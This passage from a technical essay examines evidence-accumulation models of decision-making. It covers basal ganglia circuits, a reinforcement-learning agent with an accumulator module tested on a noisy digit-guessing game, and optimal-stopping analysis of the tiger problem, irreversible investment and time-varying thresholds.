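where yᵢ is the accumulated evidence for action i, multiplied by a constant called the gain. With ν in place of y, this is the logarithm of the softmax preference in the 2018 network. In their model, the direct pathway supplies the first term. The second term comes from nuclei on the indirect pathway, which pool the activity for all the actions. It grows when several actions have strong support, so that each of them needs more evidence before the animal moves.

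This competition saves time. In a simpler "race" model, each option has its own evidence total, and the first to reach a fixed level is chosen, however close the others are. Bogacz and Gurney simulated decisions between ten options and set each model's threshold to give a 1% error rate. The race model took 676 milliseconds on average, while a simplified version of the basal ganglia circuit took 607, or 545 with its best settings.

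The model also makes the unusual prediction that the firing rate of neurons in the subthalamic nucleus should rise exponentially with their input. Recordings from two earlier studies fit an exponential curve well. This is good evidence that the neurons could do the calculation, but it doesn't establish that they use it to make decisions.

Dunovan and Verstynen, who both later helped develop the 2018 network, described the same circuit in *Believer-Skeptic Meets Actor-Critic* (2016). They called the direct pathway a "Believer" that argues for an action and the indirect pathway a "Skeptic" that argues against it. Because the resting circuit suppresses movement, the direct pathway has to overcome the indirect one before the animal acts. An animal may stay still without having decided to, because its evidence did not reach the threshold in time. An earlier paper, *Competing basal ganglia pathways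 determine the difference between stopping and deciding not to go* (Dunovan, Lynch and colleagues, 2015), reported that a model of this kind fitted people's behavior and brain scans in tasks where they had to hold back a response.

The biological evidence for this competition is mixed. Dunovan and Verstynen cite an experiment by Cui and colleagues in which neurons of both pathways became more active just before mice moved, as expected if the two pathways compete over each movement. But Kravitz and colleagues found that stimulating the direct pathway made mice move and stimulating the indirect pathway made them freeze, which also fits the older view that the two pathways control movement independently. *Multiple dynamic interactions from basal ganglia direct and indirect pathways mediate action selection* describes another possibility, that the indirect pathway holds back competing actions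 but not the chosen one.

Researchers also dispute where in the brain evidence accumulates. According to *Reward-driven changes in striatal pathway competition shape evidence evaluation in decision-making*, Katz and colleagues switched off the parietal area whose neurons appear to accumulate evidence about moving dots, and the monkeys judged the motion just as well. These disputes don't affect the network's usefulness in engineering, because its rule follows from probability theory whether or not brains use it.

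The network copies only part of this biology. The softmax makes the options compete, but each option has a single total, with no separate Skeptic that gathers evidence against it. The network also has no equivalent of the hyperdirect pathway, which Agarwal and colleagues left for future work.

### The guessing game

At the start of each episode, the environment picks a hidden digit from 0 to 9. At every step, it shows the agent a digit, which is the hidden one with probability 1 − e and otherwise one of the other nine, chosen at random. The agent can name a digit, which ends the episode, or wait for another sample. The noise level e takes the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Even at 0.8, the hidden digit is the most common, since it appears in 20% of samples and each of the others in about 9%.

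A correct answer at step t earns 30 − (t − 1) points, which is 30 points at the first step and 1 point at the thirtieth. The agent loses 30 points if it answers wrongly or hasn't answered after 30 steps.

At the first step, a right answer earns 60 points more than a wrong one, while waiting one step reduces the reward for a right answer by only one point. An agent that is 80% sure after one sample therefore gains by waiting if the next sample would raise its chance of being right above 81.4%.

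Agarwal and colleagues first simulated the task without learning to get a reference score. They counted each digit shown as one unit of evidence for that digit, ran 10,000 episodes at each of ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and kept the threshold with the highest average reward. They then trained three agents.

### How the agents learned

All three agents used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. One part of the network, the critic, estimates the discounted return from the current step onward. Another part, the actor, gives a probability to each available choice. After each choice, the algorithm calculates

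r + γ · v(next step) − v(current step),

where r is the reward and v is the critic's estimate. A positive result means that the choice turned out better than expected, so the algorithm makes it more probable. A negative result makes it less probable. An entropy bonus encourages the actor to spread its probabilities over several choices, so that it keeps exploring.

The first agent was a conventional recurrent network with 25 units in its memory. It received each digit as a four-bit binary code, such as 0110 for six, and chose among eleven actions: the ten digits and a no-op.

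The second agent had the accumulator module and only had to learn the threshold. It did not have to learn the evidence, which was set to one unit for the digit shown and zero for the others. At each step, a small network took the current digit as input and picked a threshold between 0.1 and 0.9. A2C treated this threshold as the agent's choice and made it more or less probable depending on the result. The current digit doesn't help predict the best threshold, because all ten digits play the same role in the game. The network's input also didn't include how many steps had passed, so the best it could do was learn one constant threshold for the whole episode.

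The third agent had to learn the evidence as well as the threshold, starting from the same four-bit codes as the recurrent agent. For each of the ten options, its evidence network produced a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. The agent drew a number from each distribution, multiplied it by a fixed scale factor and added it to that option's total. The random draws let A2C learn by making draws like the successful ones more probable, but they also add the agent's own noise to the totals. A separate network chose the threshold, this time between 0.5 and 0.9, so that two options could never cross it at the same time.

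The agents trained for 50,000 episodes at each noise level, starting from scratch each time, and none faced a noise level it hadn't trained on.

### The results

The table gives the average reward per episode after training. The last row shows, for comparison, a simple agent that names the first digit it sees. This agent is right with probability 1 − e, so it earns 60(1 − e) − 30 points on average.

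| Agent | e = 0 | e = 0.2 | e = 0.4 | e = 0.6 | e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fixed threshold, by simulation | 30 | 27.6 | 25 | 18.4 | −8.2 |
| Recurrent network with a no-op | 30 | 26.9 | 7.5 | −23 | −30 |
| Learned threshold, ready-made evidence | 30 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 17.4 | −13.7 |
| Learned threshold and learned evidence | 29.7 | 25.7 | 22.2 | 12.5 | −25.2 |
| Naming the first digit shown | 30 | 18 | 6 | −6 | −18 |

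Waiting clearly helps at moderate noise. At e = 0.6, the best fixed threshold earns 24 points more than naming the first digit. A right answer earns between 31 and 60 points more than a failure, depending on when it comes, so the accumulator's average of 18.4 means that it was right in at least 81% of episodes. An agent that names the first digit is right in only 40%.

The agent with ready-made evidence came within a point of the best fixed threshold at every noise level except the highest. But it had to learn only one number, because it was given the digit that each observation supported. Comparing the recurrent agent with the agent that learned its own evidence is a fairer test of the module, because both started with binary codes.

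In that comparison, the accumulator beat the recurrent agent by 15 points at e = 0.4 and 36 points at e = 0.6, but the recurrent agent was slightly better at the two lowest noise levels. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the accumulator "easily outperforms" the recurrent agent, but this is true only at e = 0.4 and above.

At e = 0.8, the agent that learned its own evidence beat the recurrent agent, but it scored −25.2, which is worse than the −18 for naming the first digit and slightly worse than the −24 for picking a digit at random without looking. By the same reasoning as before, this agent gave a right answer in at most 15% of episodes, while the first digit shown is right 20% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues say it learned "even greater patience" at high noise, but if so, the extra patience lowered its score.

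The table has one number for each agent and noise level and doesn't show how much the results varied between training runs. The gaps of about a point at low noise could be due to chance, but the gaps of 15 and 36 points are probably too large for that.

### A threshold of 0.9 is not 90% confidence

With the ready-made evidence, a threshold of 0.9 means "act when 90% sure" only at a noise level e of about 0.77. The preferences look like probabilities, but each digit shown adds one unit to its total, whatever the noise level. The correct amount to add is the log-likelihood ratio log(9(1 − e)/e), which is 3.58 at e = 0.2, 1.79 at e = 0.6 and 0.81 at e = 0.8.

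Suppose the agent sees the same digit several times in a row and nothing else. The next table compares its preference for that digit with the true probability that the digit is correct.

| Identical samples | Preference | True, e = 0.2 | True, e = 0.4 | True, e = 0.6 | True, e = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.69 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
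| 4 | 0.86 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.94 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.87 |

At e = 0.2, two matching samples make the agent 99% likely to be right, yet its preference is only 0.45. The best threshold here is therefore around 0.3 or 0.4, which lets the agent answer as soon as a digit repeats. If a designer read the threshold as a confidence level and set it to 0.9, the agent would wait for five matching samples and earn about 25 points instead of 27.6. At e = 0.8, the preference is instead too high, at 0.94 after five matching samples when the true probability of being right is 0.87.

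The agent partly corrects for this by learning the threshold from reward, just as choosing a threshold by testing on realistic data corrects for double counting. Bogacz and Gurney had found much the same in their brain model, where they chose a new threshold for each gain to keep the error rate at 1%. Decisions then took no longer when the gain was too high, and only moderately longer when it was too low.

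A threshold that corrects for the wrong scale at one noise level will be incorrect at another. If an agent learned at e = 0.2 to answer when a digit repeats, and its sensor then degraded to e = 0.8, it would keep answering at the first repeat with at most a 36% chance of being right. Its preference would still be 0.45, so the agent would have no internal sign of the change. The experiments could not have revealed this problem because each agent worked only at the noise level it had trained on.

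An agent that learns its own evidence could in principle avoid the problem by learning the correct scale. But it has no particular incentive to, because a higher threshold would largely compensate for evidence that was too strong. Before using the preferences as probabilities, a designer would have to compare them with how often the agent is right.

### Why the recurrent agent failed

At e = 0.2, the recurrent agent learned to wait, although Agarwal and colleagues say it could not. It earned 26.9 points, while an agent that answers after one sample earns 18 on average. An agent that always answers after the same number of samples earns about 25 points at best, so the recurrent agent must have adjusted its waiting to the evidence.

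This counts against the paper's explanation that a continuous network can't easily switch from waiting to acting when its input stays the same. In 64% of episodes at e = 0.2, the first two samples are both the hidden digit. To score as well as it did, the recurrent agent must usually have waited at the first sample and answered at the second, making the supposedly difficult switch. The explanation may still hold for longer waits, in which the network has to keep count of many conflicting samples.

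At higher noise, the recurrent agent failed in different ways. At e = 0.4 it scored 7.5 points, close to the 6 points for naming the first digit, so it may have answered too hastily. At e = 0.8 it almost certainly waited too long. An agent that guessed a random digit at the last possible step would be right one time in ten and average −26.9 points, and guessing earlier would score higher. The recurrent agent's average of −30 therefore means that it ran out of time without answering in practically every episode. Its behavior at e = 0.6 is less clear, partly because the paper reports the reward as −30 in the text and −23 in the table.

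At the highest noise level, then, the agent that Agarwal and colleagues present as too eager to act was too slow. Part of the reason may be the discount factor. A2C maximized the discounted return with γ = 0.95, while the table shows undiscounted rewards. At the first step, the 30-point penalty for running out of time is discounted to 30 × 0.95²⁹, or 6.8 points. Naming the first digit at e = 0.8 has an expected loss of 18 points, which isn't discounted because it comes immediately. During training, it was therefore much better never to answer than to answer at once, although never answering gets the worst possible score in the table. Discounting also distorted the training of the two accumulator agents, which may be why both fell furthest short of the best fixed threshold at e = 0.8.

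The entropy bonus may also have hurt the recurrent agent. Its weight was 5.0 for that agent, compared with 0.5 for the agent with ready-made evidence. With a bonus of weight β, the actor's probabilities settle in proportion to exp(value/β), so the agent keeps making some choices that it estimates to be worse. At e = 0.8, after one sample, naming the digit just seen is worth −18 points and naming any other digit is worth about −25. Even if the agent estimated these values correctly, and correctly valued waiting at −8, it would still guess 31% of the time. Waiting would still be by far its most probable choice. If the evaluation always took the most probable choice, an agent that rarely waited long in training could wait forever when tested.

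The accumulator agents explored more usefully. An untrained network that spreads its probability evenly over eleven actions waits only 9% of the time after the first sample, and most of its guesses name a digit it hasn't seen. The agent with ready-made evidence explored different thresholds instead. After one sample, its highest preference is 0.23, so it answers only if it picks a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2. It therefore waits about three times in four from the start, and when it does answer, it names the digit it has seen. This advantage comes from making waiting the default and doesn't depend on any limitation of recurrent networks.

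Finally, the recurrent network was small and of a simple type that dates from 1990. *Incorporating a cognitive model for evidence accumulation into deep reinforcement learning agents* (Mochizuki-Freeman, Kabir and Tiganj, 2024) compared several kinds of memory on a task that researchers also give to mice. An agent moves down a virtual corridor, sees towers on both sides, and at the end has to turn toward the side that had more. All the agents learned by A2C. The agent with a simple recurrent network of 640 units failed to learn the task in 12 million steps. Agents with a GRU or an LSTM, more elaborate designs with gates that control what the memory keeps, succeeded. So did an agent with a built-in accumulator, which learned about as fast as those two with fewer than half as many adjustable parameters.

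In the corridor, the agent cannot choose when to decide, so this experiment tests only whether it can keep a running total. Keeping a total was also part of the problem in the guessing game, so a gated network might have closed some of the gap there. Gated networks such as LSTMs were already common in reinforcement learning by 2018, as Agarwal and colleagues note. More recently, *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* (2026) reported recurrent agents that combine several samples of evidence without a built-in accumulator.

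### What the game leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the module for situations in which a bad decision has severe consequences, but the guessing game does not test such a situation. After a wrong answer, the agent loses 30 points, the environment picks a new digit, and the agent continues as before. No mistake is irreversible, and the agents could make thousands of them while they learned.

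The penalty for running out of time is also the same as the penalty for a wrong answer, so the agent has no reason for caution near the deadline. At step 30, a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or no answer loses 30, so even a random guess is better than none. Where safety mattered, an agent could decline to act and expect to lose less than by acting wrongly. Here, it can only delay, and should always answer eventually.

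An agent with a constant threshold can't follow this rule. At e = 0.8, the hidden digit takes 25 samples on average to appear five times, and by then the other nine digits have typically appeared 20 times in total. Even if those 20 are spread as evenly as possible, the preference for the hidden digit is only 0.62, so an agent with a threshold of 0.9 would often run out of time. If it lowered its threshold to zero at the last step, it would never do worse and would sometimes choose correctly. The simulated reference score is therefore not the highest possible, because the same change would improve it wherever the best fixed threshold led to any time-outs.

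The hidden digit also stays the same throughout an episode. If it could change, evidence for the old digit would delay the agent's decision. For example, with no noise and a threshold of 0.9, an agent that had seen four 3s before the digit switched to 7 would need seven 7s to reach the threshold, rather than the five it would need starting from zero.

Nunes and Gurney (2016), in *Multi-alternative decision-making with non-stationary inputs*, measured how much it hurts accuracy to add up all past evidence when the signals change. They simulated three noisy signals, with the first strongest for one second and the second strongest for the next. At the end, an agent that had added up everything since the start performed at roughly chance level in most of the settings they tried. An agent that used only the last 700 milliseconds was almost always right over a wide range of settings. A 300-millisecond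 window worked less well, mainly because the agent often failed to gather enough evidence to decide at all. A total in which old evidence gradually fades worked nearly as well as a fixed window and needed much less memory. The 2018 module uses neither a window nor fading, because its accumulators were deliberately designed never to leak.

Most reinforcement learning tasks also require many actions in a row, and each action may change what the agent should do next. The module keeps its totals from the beginning of the episode, which works when the episode ends with the first action. In a longer task, a designer would have to decide when to reset the totals and how much evidence to carry over from one action to the next. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out such changes of state. They planned to test the module on tasks with state changes, and then on Atari games.

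No such tests appear to have followed. The first author's code repository, agakshat's *evidence-accumulation*, has only the notice "Code coming soon" in place of the code. Related work has kept to simple tasks. *Towards metacognitive agents* (Pesquet and Alexandre, 2025) presents an accumulator agent that adjusts its threshold according to how far apart its totals are. The agent was tested on judging whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. As intended, it took longer to decide when the dots' motion was less uniform, but each decision was a single choice between two options.

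## Where the threshold should stand when mistakes cannot be undone

The agent in the guessing game could recover from any mistake. When an agent cannot recover, it should require more evidence before it acts. But each observation also reduces its reward, and at some point another one would take away more than it adds. Finding that point is a problem of optimal stopping, the part of probability theory that studies when to stop observing and act in order to maximize expected reward.

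### Acting now or looking once more

After each observation, the agent can compare the expected reward of the best action it could take immediately with the expected reward of observing once more and then continuing optimally, minus the penalty for that extra observation. The agent should commit as soon as the first value is at least as large as the second.

Let b be the agent's posterior, A(b) the expected reward of the best immediate action, and c the cost of waiting one step. The highest expected reward the agent can obtain from here, V(b), then satisfies the Bellman equation

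V(b) = max{ A(b), −c + E[V(b′)] },

where b′ is the posterior after the next observation and E averages over what that observation might be. V appears on both sides because the agent will face the same choice again one step later.

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, solve an equation of this kind by working backward. They pick a time so late that the agent would certainly have decided, which makes V equal to A for every posterior. From these values they calculate V one step earlier, and repeat this until they reach the start. The thresholds are the posteriors at which acting and waiting are worth the same.

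When there are two hypotheses and a right choice always pays the same, maximizing reward is equivalent to minimizing Wald's cost function:

expected cost = L · P(error) + c · (average number of observations).

Here L is the difference in reward between a right choice and a wrong one. If the two kinds of error lose different amounts of reward, each has its own term, weighted by the prior probability of the hypothesis under which it occurs. In Wald's test, the designer must choose the error rates in advance, and can do so by minimizing this cost. The calculation requires known costs and a sensor of known accuracy. Otherwise, the agent has to learn its threshold by trial and error.

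### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. The agent gains 10 points if it opens the door with the reward and loses 100 if it opens the tiger's. It can also listen, losing 1 point each time, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Suppose that the problem ends once the agent opens a door, and that the agent does not discount later rewards.

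If the agent is right about the tiger's position with probability b, opening the other door earns 110b − 100 points on average, so the agent breaks even when b is 0.91. An agent that starts at 50% and has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other has a posterior of 0.97. It already expects to gain by opening a door, but the best rule is to wait for a lead of three.

| Lead | Posterior | Expected reward of opening now | Expected reward of listening, then following the best rule |
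|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45.0 | 5.2 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

The agent should stop listening at a lead of three, where it can expect 9.4 points from opening the door. Listening again deducts 1 point, and even an agent that was certain of the right door would get only 10 for opening it, so an agent that listens again can expect at most 9.

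At a lead of two, the case for listening is less obvious. The next reading will change the lead to three or one, and both favor the same door. If the agent had to choose right after that reading, it would open that door whatever it heard and would have wasted a point. Listening is worthwhile only because the agent can keep listening if the new reading disagrees with the earlier ones. An agent that looks just one step ahead would miss this and stop too early.

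Comparing complete rules also favors a lead of three. An agent that waits for a lead of two listens 2.7 times on average, meets the tiger in 3% of cases and earns 4.0 points. With a lead of three, it listens 4.2 times, meets the tiger in 0.55% of cases and earns 5.2 points. With a lead of four, it meets the tiger in 0.1% of cases, but it listens 5.7 times and earns 4.2 points.

In the original version of the problem, the tiger moves to a random door each time the agent opens one, and the agent plays indefinitely with discounted rewards. The best rule in that version is to wait for a lead of only two, because more listening delays the next prize. Even without discounting, an agent that takes one step to open a door earns 1.08 points per step with a lead of two and 0.98 with a lead of three.

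When a mistake wastes only time, this pressure to move on can leave the agent almost no reason to gather evidence. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick, 2018) gives a formula for the best threshold when the agent earns a point for each right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and must pause for a fixed time between decisions. Suppose one second of watching brings one unit of evidence on average. With a 10-second pause, the agent should wait for a log-likelihood ratio of 2.2, which makes it right 90% of the time. With a one-second pause, the best threshold is 0.44, which gives 61% accuracy. With no pause, the agent should guess at once.

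### How much caution a larger loss calls for

If the penalty for opening the tiger's door is 1,000 points instead of 100, the break-even posterior rises to 0.99, and the best rule is to wait for a lead of four instead of three. The agent then listens 1.5 more times on average, and its expected reward falls from 5.2 points to 3.3. With a penalty of 10,000 points, the best rule is to wait for a lead of five.

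The threshold rises slowly because evidence accumulates on a logarithmic scale, with each extra reading in the lead dividing the odds of an error by 5.7. The drift-diffusion model gives an exact relationship. Let h be the threshold and v the average evidence per step. Putting the model's error rate and average decision time into Wald's cost function and setting its derivative to zero gives

e^h − e^−h + 2h = Lv/c.

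When the right side is large, h is approximately log(Lv/c), so a tenfold increase in the loss raises the threshold by about log 10, or 2.3 units of evidence, however large the loss already was.

The time the agent needs to collect those 2.3 units depends on its sensor. The next table gives the best rule for three sensors, assuming the agent must eventually open a door.

| Sensor accuracy | Loss | Required lead | Posterior | Average number of readings | Expected reward |
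|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 100 | 3 | 0.995 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 4 | 0.999 | 5.7 | 3.3 |
| 65% | 100 | 4 | 0.922 | 11.3 | −9.8 |
| 65% | 1,000 | 8 | 0.993 | 26.3 | −23.4 |
| 55% | 100 | 3 | 0.646 | 8.8 | −37.7 |
| 55% | 1,000 | 13 | 0.931 | 112.2 | −171.4 |

A tenfold larger loss lowers the agent's score by less than 2 points with the best sensor but by 134 points with the worst, mostly because the agent needs more than 100 additional readings.

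The threshold is also lower for weak sensors. With the 55% sensor and a loss of 100, the agent should open a door when it is only 65% sure, because reaching high confidence would lose more reward than the errors it prevents. A threshold that maximizes reward may therefore be unsafe. A designer who requires an error rate below 1% has to impose that limit separately and accept a lower reward.

An agent with a weak sensor should usually decline to open either door. If it can leave with a score of 0, it should do so immediately with the 65% and 55% sensors, whichever of the two losses applies. With the 85% sensor, it should stay and listen.

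The logarithmic rule also assumes that every reading adds new evidence. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the sensor has jammed and keeps indicating the same door, chosen at random. The agent will then meet the tiger at least 0.05% of the time, however long it listens. If meeting the tiger loses 100 points, this risk reduces the expected return by a negligible 0.05 points. If it loses 10,000, the reduction is 5 points, which is more than the agent can expect to earn, so it should walk away. For the largest losses, checking the sensor may help more than raising the threshold.

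### What an irreversible action gives up

An agent can sometimes recover from a mistake that loses points. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem can slam the wrong door shut and still collect the reward behind the other one, losing only 5 points. The best rule is then to listen once and open the door more likely to hide the reward, for an expected 8.25 points. When the first door it opens is final, the agent should wait for much more evidence, because it cannot use anything it learns later.

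Economists studied this effect in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in work from the same year, considered developments that destroy a natural area whose future value is uncertain. OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a government deciding whether to preserve a forest or convert it to farmland. Clearing the forest is irreversible, but a government that waits can still clear it after learning how valuable it is. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis that compares clearing the forest now with preserving it forever ignores the option to wait, so it makes clearing look too attractive.

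Waiting is also at least as good as preserving the forest forever, because a government that waits can still choose to preserve it. More generally, an agent that loses nothing by delaying has no reason to reject an action permanently. But it has a reason to delay only if it expects to learn something that could change its decision.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a firm that can pay $800 to build a factory that will produce one widget a year forever, with no further costs. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will change to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so the expected profit from building now is $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money, so it should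 wait even though building now is profitable.

This result depends on the investment being irreversible. If the firm could sell the factory after a year for the full $800, building now would be worth $414, and the firm would have no reason to wait. The result also depends on the firm being able to build later. If it had to build now or never, it should build now.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes two quantities that are often called the option value: the value of learning, given that the decision maker waits, and the net value of waiting. In the example, if the firm committed today to building next year whatever the price, it would expect $273. Learning the price before deciding raises this to $386, so the learning is worth $114 (the figures are rounded). But the delay costs $27, the difference between building now and committing to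 build a year later, which leaves a net value of waiting of $86. An agent likewise needs to know how much it could learn from the next observation and how much it loses by waiting for it.

In Pindyck's example, a single year settles all the uncertainty. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, analyze a project whose value V keeps changing at random. The firm can see the current value but not what it will be later. In the notation that Pindyck uses for this model, the firm should pay the cost I only when V reaches

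V* = I · β/(β − 1),

with

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √{[(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²}.

Here r is the interest rate, σ measures how much the project's value varies from year to year, and δ is the cost of delay, as a yearly fraction of that value. With r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%, β is 2, so the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. If σ rises to 30%, the threshold rises to 2.8 times the cost. If σ stays at 20% and δ rises to 8%, the threshold falls to 1.4 times the cost.

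The firm in McDonald and Siegel's model observes the present perfectly but still gains by waiting, because conditions may worsen after it has paid. An agent with a perfect sensor can therefore still have reason to delay an irreversible action. The tiger problem doesn't involve this kind of uncertainty, because the tiger stays still and the agent only has to find out where it is.

Dixit and Pindyck, in a 1994 book quoted by the OECD, count the lost option to wait as part of the cost of investing. In the tiger problem, opening a door at a lead of two earns 6.7 points on average but gives up the chance to continue, which is worth 7.8. The Bellman equation already includes this loss in the value of waiting, so a designer who uses it should not add a second penalty for irreversibility. A correction is needed only when the threshold comes from comparing acting now with never acting, as the break-even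 posterior of 0.91 does.

The correction can matter less than the estimates of the losses. The OECD cites a 2002 study of Costa Rica's forests, in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But this uncertainty had a considerably smaller effect than more conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. The OECD knows of few other estimates, so it is unclear how general this finding is.

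### When the threshold should fall over time

In the tiger problem, the best threshold stays the same however long the agent has been listening. The agent can't recover the points it has already lost by listening, and with a lead of two its prospects are the same after twenty readings as after two. This is true whenever the agent knows how reliable its observations are, incurs the same penalty for each one, and has no deadline. If any of these conditions fails, the best threshold may change with time.

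Suppose that half of all doors are so thick that the agent hears only random noise, and that it cannot tell which doors these are. If its first three readings agree, there is an 85% chance that they are right about where the tiger is. If it takes nine readings to reach the same lead of three, with six against three, the chance is 62%. If it takes 21, the chance is barely above 50%, because so much disagreement almost certainly means that the door is thick.

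Further listening also becomes less useful, because an agent that is probably in front of a thick door will learn little more from it. Drugowitsch and colleagues show that, when difficulty varies in their model, the posterior at which the agent should commit falls toward one half over time, even if every observation carries the same penalty. It falls faster if the decisions are harder on average, if the penalty for observing rises, or if the agent could soon move on to another decision.

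In the tasks used to illustrate a falling threshold, a right choice earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so a guess can do no harm. An agent that faces a large loss should not lower its threshold in the same way if it can safely decline to act. When listening is no longer worthwhile, it should walk away instead of opening a door at random.

Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, examine an agent that can opt out, giving up the reward but avoiding the larger penalty for an error. They find that the agent should opt out only when decisions vary in difficulty and the payoff for opting out lies in a suitable range. The tiger problem shows why difficulty must vary. If the agent knows the quality of its sensor, it is exactly where it began when its lead returns to zero, so if listening was worthwhile at the start, it still is. But an agent that started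 out unsure of its sensor's quality may have learned by then that the readings are useless, which can make opting out the better choice.

Malhotra and colleagues also find that the required lead does not always fall. It must eventually drop to zero if some decisions offer no information, but if every decision is either easy or moderately difficult, the best lead stays constant or rises. The longer such an agent has been watching, the more likely the decision is one of the harder ones, where each reading is less informative and the agent needs more of them to be equally sure. A designer must therefore specify whether a falling threshold applies to the posterior or to the lead, since the two can move in opposite directions.

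A deadline gives the agent a separate reason to lower its threshold. In the tiger problem with the 85% sensor and a loss of 100, suppose the agent can listen only a limited number of times before it must open a door. With at least three readings left, it should wait for a lead of three. With two left, a lead of two is enough, and with one left, a lead of one. In that last case, it opens a door despite a 15% chance of meeting the tiger, because another reading could not improve its choice.

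If the agent can walk away at the deadline for 0 points, its threshold hardly falls. It should still wait for a lead of three when only one reading remains. After the last reading, it should open a door if it has a lead of at least two and otherwise leave. The deadline thus lowers the threshold only to the break-even level. Whether an agent acts on weak evidence when time runs out depends largely on what happens if it does nothing.

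Often the agent does not know exactly when the deadline will come. Malhotra and colleagues describe a model by Frazier and Yu in which the deadline is random and the agent incurs a fixed penalty for missing it. The best threshold again falls throughout the decision. It falls more steeply if the deadline comes earlier on average or is less predictable.

The same logic applies to a choice between two rewards of uncertain size. According to *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, the agent should commit when the difference between its estimates reaches a threshold that shrinks over time. If the options still look similar after a long examination, the agent probably has little to lose by taking either. But it should not rush if one option might be catastrophic, because the difference between them could then be large.

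When an agent makes several related decisions in a row, the threshold may also change from one decision to the next. Nguyen and colleagues study a sequence in which each correct answer is likely to match the one before, and the agent gets feedback only at the end. The agent gets the most reward per unit of time by spending longer on the early decisions, whose evidence also helps with later ones, and answering faster toward the end.

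Researchers disagree about how closely people and animals follow these rules. Drugowitsch and colleagues analyzed two monkeys and six people who judged the direction of moving dots. They assumed that each subject behaved optimally and calculated the penalty for waiting that would make this true. The penalty was roughly constant at first and then rose rapidly. This is consistent with a falling threshold, but the results cannot show that the subjects were optimal, because the method assumes it. Malhotra and colleagues describe the evidence on whether people lower their thresholds as mixed.

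In *Learning to Allocate Limited Time to Decisions with Different Expected Outcomes*, Khodadadi, Fakhari and Busemeyer (2018) had participants watch a canoe move left and right on a screen and judge which way it would eventually go. The canoe's distance from the center was the accumulated evidence, so its position when a participant answered revealed the threshold. Easy and hard trials were mixed at random. Without a cue to the difficulty, the best strategy was a single threshold that fell over time, but participants seemed to first judge whether a trial was easy or hard and then set a threshold to match.

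When a cue did announce the difficulty, participants should have used a much lower threshold for the hard trials, which also carried smaller rewards and penalties, but several never learned to do so. *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making* describes another experiment with moving dots, in which people appeared to apply one criterion at all levels of difficulty. Most of those trials were hard, so there was little to gain from judging the difficulty first. Human behavior is therefore an uncertain guide to setting an artificial agent's threshold.

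### When waiting is the irreversible mistake

A high threshold can also do permanent harm, because it delays action. A patient may deteriorate while a doctor orders more tests. *Self-motion perception and sequential decision-making* notes that a moving animal may hit an obstacle if it doesn't act in time. An agent that treats inaction as safe will wait too long in such cases.

Suppose a medical agent has to decide whether to recommend surgery for a patient who may be bleeding internally. The agent loses 10 points for an unnecessary operation and 1,000 for a death. Another test takes an hour, during which a bleeding patient has a 2% chance of dying. Surgery now would certainly save a bleeding patient.

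If the probability of bleeding is b, an hour's delay loses 0.02 × 1,000 × b, or 20b points, on average. At best, the test shows for certain whether the patient is bleeding and spares a healthy patient an operation, which saves 10(1 − b) points on average. The loss from delay exceeds this saving whenever b is above one third. The agent's threshold for recommending surgery should therefore be a posterior of one third or lower, even though the operation is irreversible and, at that posterior, probably unnecessary. If the hourly risk were 0.1% instead of 2%, the agent could rule out further testing on these grounds only when b was above 91%.

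The agent needs a much stricter threshold for discharge than for surgery. If b is the probability of a bleed and an untreated bleed is always fatal, discharge loses an average of 1,000b points, compared with 10(1 − b) for surgery. The agent should therefore discharge the patient rather than operate only when it is at least 99% sure that there is no bleed. If it used a single confidence level for both actions, such as 95%, it would wait too long to operate and discharge patients too soon.

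The same problem arises when a good opportunity might disappear. McDonald and Siegel consider a project whose value could suddenly fall to zero, for example because a competitor brings out a better product. This risk has the same effect as a higher discount rate. In the earlier example with r and δ at 4% and σ at 20%, a 4% yearly chance of losing the project lowers the threshold from 2 times the project's cost to 1.6 times.

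Climate policy can bring irreversible losses whether a government acts or waits, as the OECD points out. If warming turns out to be less harmful than expected, a government that acts now will have spent money it can never recover. But warming continues while it waits, and some of the damage may be permanent. The government cannot use the value of keeping options open to decide whether to wait unless it estimates how large each loss is and how quickly the uncertainty will shrink.

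Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in some sense because time moves in one direction. This is true of a lost hour as well as a patient's death. A rule against irreversible actions therefore gives an agent no guidance when every choice, including waiting, permanently closes off some possibilities. The agent has to compare the size and probability of the losses each choice would cause.

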